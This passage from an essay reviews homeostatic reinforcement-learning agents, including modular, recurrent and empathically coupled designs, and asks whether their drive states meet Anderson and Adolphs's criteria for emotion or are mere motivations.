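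This gives an internal deficit many more effects than it has in an agent that can only press a lever, and having many effects is part of what Anderson and Adolphs mean by generalization. But these effects are all ways of meeting the deficit, just as a hungry animal walks, searches and eats. In the honeybees, by contrast, shaking changed the response to an unrelated odour.

The review describes a possible agent whose internal variables affect one another. An infection pushes immune signals away from their normal level. A fever moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps clear the infection. An agent that minimises drive over the long run would therefore accept the fever, even though its drive rises at first. Yoshida and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not an experimental result. Such an agent would coordinate changes across its whole body, which is another item on the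 extended list and one that an agent with only a single energy store cannot satisfy.

### One learner or several

Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines all the agent's needs into one number, called drive. This makes drive a candidate for a central state, since many needs feed into it and it shapes everything the agent learns. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an agent requires such a number.

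Their agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different area. An agent could see the resource levels in the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. The internal levels began at 0.5, had setpoints of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its internal levels were falling.

Both designs used deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. The first agent had one network and one reward, the fall in its overall drive. The second had four networks, each rewarded for only one need. To choose a move, the second agent added up the four networks' values for each direction and took the direction with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor to suit the single network.

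The single-network agent did better the longer its initial period of random movement lasted. The four-network agent matched or beat the best single-network agents even when only 1 per cent of its moves were random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need makes the agent explore in ways that help the networks for its other needs learn. When thirst determines the agent's direction, the food network receives input from places it would not have led the agent to.

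Halfway through the agents' lives, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, far above its setpoint, so that the agent could not change it. The four-network agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single-network agent's other levels drifted and did not clearly recover. Dulberg and colleagues treat this as a test of how each design handles unfamiliar values, but all four networks in the four-network agent also received the unfamiliar 20 as input.

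A further reason may lie in the drive formula. With the exponents they used (n = 4 and m = 2), correcting a deficit of 1 normally brings a reward of 1. If another level is stuck 15 units above its setpoint, correcting the same deficit lowers drive only from about 225.002 to 225, a reward of about 0.002. One need that the agent cannot meet therefore almost eliminates the reward for meeting the others. In the modular agent, each network's reward does not depend on the other needs.

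A 2023 follow-up by Dulberg and colleagues, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, reports that modular agents also cope well with changing environments and keep regulating themselves as the number of conflicting needs grows.

These results make it harder to identify an agent's emotion with its overall drive. The modular agent regulates itself better, yet it never computes an overall drive. It has four separate drives and adds up the values based on them only to choose a move. Someone who thinks drive is the central state would have to say either that this agent has four emotions at once, or that it has none while an agent that regulates itself worse has one. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that modular agents could help explain psychological conflict in people, but they measured only exploration and regulation.

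### Memory that outlasts the need

Two agents in the same place with full energy stores will behave identically if each stores a separate value for every state in a table and the two tables are the same. This is true even if one agent nearly starved a moment ago. Once its energy is back at the setpoint, the near-starvation can affect its behavior only through changes made to the table.

At each step, a recurrent network combines its new input with a set of numbers left over from the previous step, called the hidden state. Homeostatic agents usually use a design called long short-term memory, or LSTM, in which learned gates control how much of the old hidden state to keep. The agent's action depends on the hidden state as well as on current input, so recent hunger can keep influencing behaviour after it has gone. If the agent also bases its estimate of future reward on the hidden state, a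 recent shortage could leave that estimate too low or too high for a while.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) used an LSTM in an agent that had to find food in one of three places. Choosing the right place produced food 90 per cent of the time, and the food had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. The agent could also rest. Its energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with each meal, so it had to eat on about two steps in five. It died if its energy went more than 1 unit above or below the setpoint, so an agent that started at the setpoint would last about 20 steps without food.

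Yoshida trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. At intervals during training, he froze the network's weights and measured how long the agent survived, up to 2,000 steps. With the weights fixed, the agent could adjust to a new food location only by using its current inputs and hidden state.

The main agent received its energy level and its previous action. It lived longer than a comparison agent that received only its energy level and did not survive long. It did even better when it received its last four energy levels instead of one, presumably because relief is a difference between two successive levels. A third agent, which also received the reward directly, quickly learned to survive for the full 2,000 steps.

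The comparison agent did not receive its previous action as input, and Yoshida does not say that it also lacked the LSTM. The experiment therefore shows that knowing one's last action helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from memory. It also measures survival, not persistence. To test for persistence, an experimenter would have to make the agent hungry, restore its energy and see whether it still behaved differently from an agent that had never been hungry. Even a lasting difference might mean only that the agent remembered where the food was. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* proposes that such a network's internal dynamics could produce a model of the world, but the architecture it describes is hypothetical.

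### Vulnerability and other agents

In most of these simulations the agent can act just as well when starving as when full. Yoshida and the neuroscientist Kingson Man want agents to be vulnerable, meaning that a worsening internal state makes it harder for an agent to look after itself. Laurencon and colleagues' fatigue thresholds already work this way to some extent. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man combined this idea with the question of what would lead one homeostatic agent to help another. They extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

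Their simplest simulation is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it. The simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps. The Possessor has an LSTM and learns by PPO.

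Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first observed only its own energy level, and its drive depended only on that level. The second also received the Partner's energy level as an input, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not observe the Partner's energy, but half the Partner's drive was added to its own, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

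The second Possessor could observe the Partner's need but, like the first, rarely passed food, and its simulations stayed short. The third passed food often but indiscriminately, because it could not tell when the Partner was hungry. The fourth passed more of its food when the Partner needed it.

The reason is clearest in a second simulation, where energy varies continuously around a setpoint of zero and the Possessor has to carry food along a row of five positions. Drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint, a meal adds 0.1 units of energy, and reward is 100 times the fall in drive. If the Possessor's energy is −0.2 and the Partner's is −0.5, eating lowers the Possessor's drive from 0.04 to 0.01 and earns it a reward of 3. Passing the food instead lowers the Partner's drive from 0.25 to 0.16. A Possessor that only observes this fall earns nothing, while one with coupled drives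 earns 100 times half the fall, or 4.5.

In some of the 2025 paper's experiments, the Possessor no longer had direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent displayed five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own five numbers, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's. Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times in the row of five positions. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived when the Possessor had trained its decoder. Where there are two figures, they come from two ways of presenting the Partner's display to the Possessor.

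| Version of the Possessor | Receives information about the Partner's state | Partner's drive counts towards its own | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | 342 and 356 |
| Affective empathy | Only through its drive | Yes | 2,147 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 2,625 and 2,812 |

Energy fell by 0.003 per step and an agent died at −1, so a Partner that started at the setpoint and never ate would survive about 333 steps. The Possessors with cognitive empathy therefore barely helped their Partners. Untrained decoders also prolonged average survival in the coupled versions, to between 1,125 and 1,628 steps, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and cannot yet explain.

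Only Yoshida and Man's third simulation makes the agents vulnerable. Two agents move freely around a field, and either becomes unable to move if its energy falls below −0.7. Accidents also disable a mobile agent about once in 2,000 steps. A disabled agent loses 0.001 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so its partner has about 300 steps to bring it food. Each agent has a selfish reason to keep the other alive, since it may need rescuing itself. Yet only agents with coupled drives learned to help. Yoshida and Man varied the coupling but not the vulnerability, so we don't know what difference vulnerability made.

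They call the five numbers "emotional expressions" and the added term in the drive a form of empathy. But the numbers are a scrambled copy of an energy level, and the experiments measure food-sharing and survival. Coupling does add a new cause of drive. Even when the Possessor's own energy store is full, its drive can now rise because of something that has happened to another agent. This is a step towards the many causes and many effects that Adolphs looks for, and it makes the state harder to describe as plain hunger. However, the programmers made the Partner's need count as the Possessor's own, and the Possessor learned only to act on that need.

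### Unsolved problems

The 2025 review is labelled a perspective, and Gutkin is one of its three authors, so it is partly a case for the research programme. It presents homeostatic reinforcement learning as a theory of motivation, with possible uses in robotics and psychiatry. One proposal it cites is that a distorted drive function causes the loss of pleasure in depression. Another extends setpoints to money, on the idea that people treat financial goals as levels to reach.

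Exploration is still difficult for an agent with several needs. When it finds water it should drink, but it must also leave to look for food, and the best moment to leave changes as its stores run down. Methods that learn a model of the environment might help, but they would need to be adapted because the reward for the same outcome varies with the agent's internal state. Yoshida and colleagues suggest giving an agent a model of its own body and letting it learn about the world, much as people can predict when they will be hungry without knowing where they will find food. Laurencon and colleagues add that learning may fail to converge when there are many internal variables, and that nobody knows how to define drives for complex human goals.

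The review also discusses evidence that hunger changes how animals treat one another, including how they care for their young. In one experiment it cites, a shortage of energy made animals less likely to help others. Yoshida and colleagues speculate that their framework could explain such effects. Coupled drives already imply that an agent short of energy can become less helpful. In the example above, a Possessor with an energy level of −0.2 gets more reward from feeding a Partner at −0.5 than from eating. If the Possessor's own energy drops to −0.6, eating gives it a reward of 11 and passing the food still gives it only 4.5, so on immediate reward alone it keeps the food.

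## The view that the agent has a functional emotion

According to Adolphs and Andler's functionalism, an emotion is whatever plays the right causal role. Someone who accepts this view can argue that a homeostatic agent already has a functional emotion, because its internal variables behave as the four criteria require.

Nobody seems to have published this argument, although roboticists have long linked homeostasis with emotion. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, describes designers who connected emotion to every part of the learning loop: the reward, the agent's description of its situation, its estimates of value and its choice of action. The reward often depended on homeostatic variables, so an agent got no reward for food it didn't need. Other designers had their robots display emotions only to communicate with people. None of this work tested an agent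 against the four criteria, so the case has to be an argument from Anderson and Adolphs's definitions and Keramati and Gutkin's equations rather than an experimental result.

Adolphs gives this view some support. He describes the features of emotion as ones an engineer would build into an artificial system that needed states to control behaviour more flexibly than a reflex and faster than deliberate planning. *Animal emotion* calls the 2014 definition very broad, which makes it easier to meet. The agent to test is Keramati and Gutkin's basic one, which stores its learned values in a table.

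### Scalability

Drive can take any value from zero upwards, so it comes in degrees. Anderson and Adolphs also look for cases where a rise in intensity changes the kind of behaviour, as when an octopus stops hiding and jets away. A rise in drive can also change the kind of behaviour the agent shows.

Suppose that fetching a unit of food costs the agent a unit of water, and that it is already one unit short of water. The exponents are still n = 4 and m = 2, and the agent chooses by immediate reward. With an energy deficit of 1, the trip would raise its drive from 1.4 to 4, so it stays put. With a deficit of 2, the trip would leave its drive unchanged at 4.1. With a deficit of 3, the trip lowers its drive from 9.1 to 5.7, so the agent goes. As hunger rises in equal steps, the agent switches from resting to foraging. The threshold at 2 follows from how the formula weighs one deficit against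 another, whereas the programmers of Laurencon and colleagues' simulation set its fatigue thresholds by hand.

Behaviour also changes when a different need becomes dominant. An agent with an energy deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 2 gets a reward of 4.2 from a unit of food and 0.8 from a unit of water, so it eats. If its water deficit grows to 4, the rewards become 1.9 for food and 5.6 for water, so it drinks. This is less like the octopus. The agent's overall drive, which measures how badly off it is, has grown from 9.8 to 18.4, but its choice depends on the separate deficits. An agent with an energy deficit of 5 and no thirst has an even higher drive, 25, and it eats.

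### Valence

The agent shows approach and withdrawal, the simplest pair of opposite behaviours. It learns to seek outcomes that bring positive reward and to avoid those that bring negative reward. It also responds to the same object in opposite ways, approaching a unit of food when it is short of energy and avoiding it when its energy store is full.

Drive is harder to fit to this criterion because it has only one sign. Yoshida and Man define it as zero or greater, so an agent can do no better than to have none. But fear also has only one sign, and it is widely accepted as an emotion. Laurencon and colleagues similarly call drive a measure of discomfort, and they treat reward as the animal's gain or loss of comfort.

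The label is weak evidence for this view, since the same function has been described in other terms. Yoshida and colleagues call it a "motivation" energy function. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it is equivalent to information-theoretic surprise, which here means how improbable a given internal state is for an organism of a given species. Gutkin is an author of all three papers, so the different terms don't mark a division between rival schools. The way drive works does support the comparison with fear, because drive varies in strength, the agent acts to get rid of it, and its absence is a kind of calm.

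The agent's deficit state has no pleasant counterpart, however. An agent at its setpoint has a drive of zero and earns a reward of zero, so none of its variables corresponds to being pleased. The closest state is relief, which lasts one step and requires a prior deficit. Adolphs considers mating and play the core positive emotions, and Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers neither. A functionalist can accept this, since a creature capable only of fear would still be capable of an emotion.

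Another complication is that drive doesn't depend on the direction of the deviation from the setpoint. An agent that is 2 degrees too cold has the same drive, 4, as one that is 2 degrees too hot, but the first warms itself and the second cools itself. An observer applying Darwin's principle would infer opposite emotions from these opposite behaviours. The internal states do differ, because one is below the setpoint and the other is above it. Laurencon and colleagues' agent receives the signed distance of each variable from its setpoint, which captures this difference, but not the variables' actual levels. Deviating in either direction is bad for the agent, so here, as with the widened eyes of fear and the narrowed eyes of disgust, opposite movements don't correspond to good and bad.

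Yoshida and Man argue that homeostatic variables are not arbitrary, because the agent's survival and ability to function depend on them. This is their answer to the objection that a low number in a computer isn't bad for anything. Yoshida and colleagues also cite an argument that the properties of drive are compatible with the way an animal's chance of survival falls as its internal state worsens. This link to survival gives negative valence some content beyond the programmer's definition, but only where a bad internal state can harm the agent. Yoshida and Man's agents meet that condition because they can die, unlike the agents in Keramati and Gutkin's own simulations.

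### Persistence

According to Anderson and Adolphs, emotional behaviours, or the variables associated with them, "often outlast the stimuli that elicit them". Whether the agent's drive outlasts its stimulus depends on what counts as the stimulus.

On a loose reading, the stimulus is the event that caused the deficit, and the agent easily meets the criterion of persistence. Suppose an agent at its setpoint makes three hard climbs, each burning one unit of energy. Its deficit rises to 1, then 2, then 3, and its drive to 1, then 4, then 9. When the climbing stops, its drive stays at 9 until it eats. In Keramati and Gutkin's equations, each outcome adds to the internal state left by the last one, so the state is a running total. Anderson and Adolphs suggest that a similar running total may explain both scalability and persistence in animals.

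On a strict reading, the stimulus is the deficit itself. Anderson and Adolphs allow this, because their definition of emotion includes internal stimuli. The agent recalculates its drive from its internal state at every step, so if a programmer refilled the energy store directly, drive would fall to zero at once and the agent would stop looking for food. In animals, by contrast, heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat. Anderson and Adolphs also describe an experiment in which male fruit flies kept singing their courtship song for minutes after researchers briefly activated a group of their neurons.

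One of Adolphs's arguments helps to choose between the readings. He asks which parts of the nervous system belong to an emotion and which only cause it or carry out its effects. A person can be afraid in a dream, so the retina is not part of fear. A completely paralysed person can also be afraid, so the motor neurons are not part of it either.

The same reasoning applies to the energy store. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent reads its internal state perfectly, though they suggest dropping this assumption to model disorders such as anorexia. If a faulty sensor reads half full when the store is full, the agent will look for food just as a hungry one does. If the sensor reads full when the store is half full, the agent will ignore food. The reading is therefore part of the state that controls behaviour, and the store is outside that state, as the retina is outside fear. An empty store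 is then a stimulus that is still present, so the agent stays hungry after the climb for much the same reason that a person goes on seeing a lamp that is still on.

This favours the strict reading, which drive fails, probably for a good reason. Suppose the sensor lagged, so that its output moved only halfway towards the true level at each step. After the agent had repaired a deficit of 4, the sensor would still show a deficit of 2, then 1, and the agent would eat past its setpoint. A lag like this is a fault in a regulator, but it may be useful in an animal that has just escaped a predator, because a predator that has gone out of sight could still be close, while a full energy store carries no similar risk.

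Strength and duration can also vary independently. *Examining affective structure in chickens*, a study that measured versions of all four properties, raises the possibility that some unpleasant events have mild but long-lasting effects while others have powerful but brief ones. The study used a conditioned place preference test, in which an animal learns to seek or avoid a neutral place that experimenters have paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. Drive can show both patterns. A water deficit of 1 lasts all day if there is no water, and an energy deficit of 5 disappears after one large meal. But in both cases the duration depends on the surroundings and not on anything in the agent.

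Learned values outlast a repaired deficit. Suppose an agent with a full energy store enters a ravine and loses 5 units of energy. Its drive goes from 0 to 25, so its reward is −25. If it adds a tenth of each prediction error to the learned value, the value of entering the ravine falls from 0 to −2.5. The agent then eats until its store is full, but the value stays at −2.5 until it enters the ravine again, because it revises the value of an action only when it takes that action.

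This is a different kind of persistence from the flies' agitation. A person who is afraid of dogs has that fear even while asleep, in the sense that a dog would frighten him if he met one. Philosophers call this a disposition, as opposed to an episode of fear, which begins and ends. The value stored for the ravine is a disposition. It doesn't fade with time, and it doesn't affect what the agent does elsewhere. A recurrent network or a separate mood variable could give an agent a trace that fades, but the basic agent has neither.

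### Generalization

The agent generalizes almost perfectly in one direction, from many causes to one state, which Adolphs calls "fan-in". Keramati and Gutkin's model produces this fan-in by representing every event only by its effect on the regulated variables. An agent that has lost 2 units of energy by running is in the same internal state as one that has lost them by missing a meal, and the two will behave the same way if their tables match. Drive extends the fan-in by combining hunger, thirst and cold in one number.

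The other direction is the "fan-out" from one state to many effects. A change in the internal state alters the worth of every outcome, including outcomes that serve other needs. In the earlier example, a unit of food is worth 3 to an agent whose only problem is an energy deficit of 2, but about 0.8 if the agent also has a water deficit of 3. Thirst also makes losses matter less. Losing a unit of energy is worth −5 to the first agent and −2.9 to the thirsty one.

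This looks like an emotion influencing matters unrelated to its cause, but it differs from the effect of shaking on the honeybees. The shaken bees responded to an ambiguous odour as though they expected something bad. Thirst shrinks both the gains and the losses from food, so food matters less to a thirsty agent, but the agent doesn't expect worse results from it.

The effect also depends on an exponent that the modeller chooses. If m is 1 and n is 2, drive is the sum of the squared deficits, so each need affects reward separately, and the agent in the example gets a reward of 3 from the food however thirsty it is. When m is greater than 1, taking the root makes the reward for reducing one deficit depend on the others. The agent therefore meets this part of the criterion with only some drive functions, although all of them make it regulate its internal state.

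Anderson and Adolphs are concerned with bodily and mental effects as well as changes in value. Even hunger in a fruit fly makes certain dopamine neurons more active, which increases the response of the fly's taste neurons to sugar. The basic agent's deficits cannot affect its senses this way. A hungry agent receives the same information about its surroundings as a full one, and its internal state has effects only through the values of its actions. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a broader role for internal state, in which variables that track an agent's viability also shape its exploration and the goals it sets. However, the paper offers the biology as conceptual motivation, not as a blueprint for a machine.

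The most serious limit is that a table-based agent, unlike the bees, can't carry a bad experience over even to the same place when it is slightly hungrier. An agent with 11 possible levels of energy, 11 of water, 20 places and 4 actions stores 9,680 separate values. Each starts at zero, and the agent can learn it only by taking that action in that place at those levels. The agent that lost energy in the ravine entered it with a full store. If it comes back one unit short of energy, it will use a different value, which is still zero, and it may walk straight in.

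Keramati and Gutkin describe a version without this problem, alongside their simulation of McFarland's key-pecking experiment. This agent learns what outcome each action brings and calculates the reward from its current internal state, rather than storing a value for each action. Suppose it has learned, while mildly hungry, that a certain path leads to a unit of food. When its energy deficit reaches 5 for the first time, it can calculate that the food will lower its drive from 25 to 16 and is therefore worth 9. When its internal state changes, the values of all the outcomes it knows about change at once. The table-based agent's successors achieve something similar with neural networks. An advocate of functional emotion has a stronger case with one of these agents than with the basic one.

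### The variables against the criteria

The table shows which of the four criteria each of the basic agent's five variables meets. To count as persistent in the strict sense used here, a state must outlast both the deficit and the event that caused it.

| Variable | Scalability | Valence | Persistence | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state (H) | Yes, separately for each need | Too little and too much lead to opposite actions, but both are bad | No, though it outlasts the event | Many causes; affects all behaviour the agent has learned |
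| Drive (D) | Yes | Negative or absent, never positive | No, it vanishes when the deficit does | Combines all needs; links their effects on reward if m is above 1 |
| Drive-reduction reward (r) | Yes | Positive or negative | No, it lasts one step | Any outcome can produce it; it changes one stored value at a time |
| Learned value | Yes | Positive or negative | Yes, but as a disposition | Only to combinations the agent has met |
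| Prediction error | Yes | Positive or negative | No, it lasts one step | Any surprise can produce it; it changes one stored value at a time |

Scalability barely narrows the candidates, since every variable in the model is a number. If persistence is applied strictly, only learned values meet it, and they are tied to particular situations. The variables that can be positive or negative are either momentary or dispositional. Therefore, no single variable meets all four criteria.

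### One state or several

A critic can say that this settles the matter, because the four criteria are supposed to describe a single state. An advocate who attributes persistence to the learned values, valence to the reward and generalization to drive is describing three different states.

An argument that Anderson and Adolphs make about brains could serve as a reply. They doubt that a central state has to be located in a single structure. Evolution may have assembled it from existing parts, so that its properties belong to "distinct but coupled systems", some of which also serve purposes unrelated to emotion. Their example of a possible centre for fear is the amygdala, which has several subdivisions. One part of its central nucleus controls behaviour, heart rate and hormones, while the lateral amygdala is important for learning what to fear. If this arrangement can count as one state, an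 energy level, a drive and a set of learned values might too.

The agent's variables even have proposed counterparts in connected parts of the brain. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the hypothalamus monitors the body's needs and that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the prediction error. They suggest that neurons releasing the chemical orexin connect the two. These neurons respond to hunger and excite the dopamine neurons.

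On its own, though, this reply would count too many things as emotions. A car's fuel level is graded, its steering turns in opposite directions, and its odometer keeps a lasting record. These parts are connected, but nobody would say they make up an emotion. The reply therefore needs a limit on which parts can be counted together. Adolphs describes the brain's central emotion structures as so densely connected in both directions that scientists should model them as a single system. The basic agent is simpler. Its internal state determines its drive, drive determines reward, reward changes the learned values, and the values determine action. The later steps affect the internal state only through the agent's actions on the world.

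Anderson and Adolphs propose a stricter test, which is that disturbing a central state should change its many effects together. Their example is the fruit fly's body clock, which consists of several interacting proteins. When geneticists altered a component of the clock, the daily rhythms of many processes changed in parallel, but when they altered a process the clock controls, only that process changed. The clock counts as one state, even though it has several parts, because these experiments distinguish it from its effects.

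A programmer can run the same test on the agent. Lowering the reading of the energy store from 10 to 5 changes which way a trained agent walks, what it consumes and which risks it takes in every situation it has learned about. Changing a single stored value affects its behaviour in one situation, and perhaps later in the situations that lead there. By the standard used for the fly's clock, the reading behaves like part of the central state and the stored value like one of its effects.

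Drive is a surprisingly weak candidate for a functional emotion, because its overall level usually doesn't affect what the agent does. Suppose the programmer adds 100 to the agent's drive at every step. Reward is the difference between two drives, so the extra 100 cancels out, and the agent learns and behaves exactly as it would have without it. Laurencon and colleagues' agent uses predicted drive directly when it chooses an action, but the extra 100 raises the score of every action equally and so leaves the choice unchanged. An agent with a very high drive can therefore behave exactly like an agent with none if their drives change by the same amounts. Overall drive influences all behaviour at once only under a rule like the one Keramati and Gutkin proposed for habits in 2011, which multiplies every stored value by the proportional change in drive.

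The best candidate for a central state is therefore the internal state as the agent reads it. The modular agent of Dulberg and colleagues regulates itself well without calculating an overall drive, but this is no longer a difficulty, because the agent still reads its four internal levels and they influence everything it does.

Adolphs notes that some features on his list belong to the emotional state itself, and others to the way a mechanism uses the state to cause behaviour. Scalability and persistence seem to belong to the state, and valence and generalization to its use. The energy reading has no positive or negative sign of its own and produces no behaviour in an untrained agent, but a pattern of activity in a fly's neurons isn't good or bad in isolation either. The pattern counts as negative because it makes the fly withdraw. In the same way, a low energy reading can have valence because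 a trained agent that has it seeks food and avoids whatever would lower the reading further. The critic's demand that one variable contain all four properties was therefore too strong. One variable has to be central, and the others can be part of the mechanism through which it affects behaviour.

On this version of the argument, a trained agent has a single central state that is scalable, has valence through its effects and generalizes as far as the agent's learning allows. The state lacks persistence in the strict sense. It may still qualify, since Anderson and Adolphs ask for "some or all" of the properties and say only that emotional behaviours often outlast their stimuli. But they use persistence to help distinguish emotions from reflexes, and valence can't make that distinction because reflexes have it too. The case for a functional emotion therefore rests mainly on the scalability and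 generalization of a state that people call hunger in animals.

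## The view that the agent is driven, not emotional

The best candidate for an emotion in the basic agent is its reading of how much energy or water it lacks. Most people would call this state hunger or thirst in an animal, and psychologists usually class both as motivations. Modellers do the same. Keramati and Gutkin introduce drive as a "mapping from the physiological to the motivational state", and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends their theory, says they define motivation and call it drive. A critic can go further and argue that the agent has only motivations, most simply by comparing it with a hungry animal.

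### Hunger and the four criteria

Hunger seems to meet the four criteria about as well as fear does. It comes in degrees, and *Animal emotion* illustrates scalability with a food-deprived rat that presses a lever faster or for longer. Hunger makes the animal approach food and can last for hours. Either the smell of a good meal or low blood sugar can trigger it, and its effects go beyond eating. According to Keramati and Gutkin, the hunger hormone ghrelin promotes feeding and excites the brain's dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit both.

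If hunger meets the criteria for emotion but is not an emotion, an agent can also meet them without having an emotion. The criteria would still distinguish the agent's state from a reflex, but not from a motivation such as hunger.

One reply is that hunger fails the criteria when they are applied strictly. The shaken honeybees expected a bad outcome from an odour that had nothing to do with the shaking, and it isn't obvious that hunger has this effect. The effect is also hard to test for, because hunger changes how much the outcomes matter to the agent. Suppose an agent meets a cue that could mean either a unit of food or the loss of a unit of energy, and drive is the square of the deficit. With a deficit of 2, the food reduces drive by 3 and the loss increases it by 5, so responding to the cue is worthwhile only if the chance of food is above 62.5 per cent. With a deficit of 5, the figures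 are 9 and 11, and the threshold falls to 55 per cent. The hungrier agent will therefore look more optimistic even if both agents judge the odds identically.

This reply preserves the criteria but doesn't support the claim that the agent has emotions, because the agent's energy reading lacks the same kind of carry-over. An advocate of functional emotion would do better to accept hunger as an emotion, as Anderson and Adolphs come close to doing.

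### Craig's homeostatic emotions

Anderson and Adolphs allow that an emotion's trigger can be inside the body. They say hunger is "sometimes called a 'homeostatic emotion'" and cite a 2003 article by the neuroanatomist A. D. Craig, *A new view of pain as a homeostatic emotion*.

Craig's main subject was pain, which many researchers had treated as a branch of the sense of touch. He argued that pain is both a sensation of the body's condition and a motivation to do something about it. He grouped hunger, thirst, itch and the feelings of heat and cold with pain. All of these are homeostatic because the motivation serves to keep the body in balance, as when someone who feels cold looks for a coat.

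Craig's term "homeostatic emotion" doesn't settle whether the agent is emotional or merely driven, because motivation is part of what he means by it. Someone who calls hunger a motivation and someone who calls it a homeostatic emotion could agree on every fact about hunger. Craig's term also includes a conscious sensation, which Anderson and Adolphs don't require and which nobody has shown in a homeostatic agent. The agent's deficit clearly corresponds only to the motivational part of Craig's idea.

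A common argument for not counting hunger as an emotion is that emotions respond to events outside the body, whether real, remembered or imagined, while hunger responds to events inside it. But the smell of cooking comes from outside the body and can make someone hungry. Anderson and Adolphs also point out that many human emotions, perhaps most, arise when people anticipate or recall something that isn't present. For example, a person lying awake in a quiet room can be afraid of dying. The trigger is a thought, but the fear is clearly about something, and that may distinguish it from hunger better than the location of the trigger does.

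### What a deficit is about

Psychologists such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer developed appraisal theories, which treat an emotion as an evaluation of what an event means for the person or animal. For example, a tiger a few feet away causes fear, but may cause excitement if it is behind a strong fence. In Anderson and Adolphs's summary of these theories, the organism keeps re-evaluating a stimulus in its context, often through a fixed sequence of checks.

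By this standard, an energy reading of 8 is no more an emotion than a fuel gauge reading is, because it represents a quantity but doesn't represent anything as dangerous or worth having. Advocates of functional emotion can't simply reject the standard, because Adolphs and Andler's extended list of features includes an appraisal of the stimulus. Anderson and Adolphs do disagree with appraisal theorists, but about whether an emotion includes its effects.

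The agent has something like an appraisal in its reward formula, though not in its energy reading. The reward depends on how an outcome relates to a need, so the same unit of food is good for a hungry agent and bad for a full one, much as whether a tiger is a threat depends on whether there is a fence. The learned value also depends on what the agent can do. An agent with a deficit of 2 and food within reach expects a total reward of 3.9. If there is no food anywhere and its deficit stays constant, it expects zero.

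The agent's appraisal is limited because it reduces everything to one number. Danger and loss both lower that number, whereas appraisal theorists use several checks so that they can tell fear from sadness. The agent can at most tell better from worse. That may be enough for Anderson and Adolphs, who don't require any particular human emotion.

The agent's learned values also have something like an object. The value it stored after losing energy in the ravine is about entering the ravine, whereas the energy reading is only about the agent's own energy store. The appraisal objection is therefore strong when applied to the energy deficit, but weaker when applied to what the agent has learned about its surroundings.

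### Before and after the reward

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) distinguishes motivation from emotion by timing. He defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or avoid. An animal is in a motivational state while it anticipates a reward or punisher and acts to get or avoid it. An emotional state follows when the reward or punisher arrives, ends or fails to appear. The same piece of food can therefore first motivate an animal and then cause an emotion.

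Rolls holds that hunger regulates how rewarding food is, in response to signals such as blood glucose and stretching of the stomach. This gives internal needs a more specific role than the view some people hold that motivations come from internal needs and emotions from external events. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the energy reading plays almost exactly the role Rolls gives hunger, because it determines whether a unit of food is worth 9 or 3. On Rolls's account, the advocate's best candidate for an emotion is therefore a motivation.

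Rolls's account doesn't make the agent merely driven, however. Food is a reward, and any state produced by receiving it is emotional by his definition. He also counts relief as an emotion, which occurs when something punishing stops or fails to happen. If an expected reward doesn't come, the result is frustration or anger when the animal can do something about it, and sadness when it can't. Frustration can make the animal work harder, so an emotion can also motivate. The basic agent has a reward signal when it eats and a negative prediction error when expected food is missing, although each lasts only one step.

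Rolls also restricts which creatures can have emotions. He doesn't count light as a reward for a single-celled organism that moves towards it, because the response is fixed. He suggests keeping the word "drive" for states that lead only to fixed responses, so a "driven" agent in his sense would be much simpler than Keramati and Gutkin's. To have emotions, an animal must be able to learn an arbitrary action to get a reward. One test is whether a rat can learn either to raise its tail or to lower it to get the same food.

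*Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which four-day-old chicks had to walk away from food to get it. Most failed because they couldn't consistently suppress the impulse to approach it. The basic agent would not have this problem. All its actions start with a stored value of zero, so with enough practice it will learn whichever direction brings food.

The agent's hunger is in some ways cruder than an animal's. Rolls emphasises that an animal that has eaten its fill of one food usually still wants others, which helps it get a range of nutrients. If two foods have the same effect on the basic agent's regulated variables, both stop being rewarding at the same time.

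### Acting when nothing is wrong

Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of rats that learned to expect alcohol is the hardest case to explain on the view that the agent has only needs. The agent starts to warm itself when the cue appears, while its drive is still zero, so it has no deficit to act on.

In the earlier example, a cue signals that the temperature will drop by 4 degrees. If γ is 0.9, the learned value is −1.44 for waiting for the cold and −0.76 for warming up by 2 degrees first. If no cold were coming, waiting would be worth zero. The cue therefore makes both options bad, and the agent takes the less bad one. A hungry agent next to food is in the opposite position, because it has a high drive but a positive learned value.

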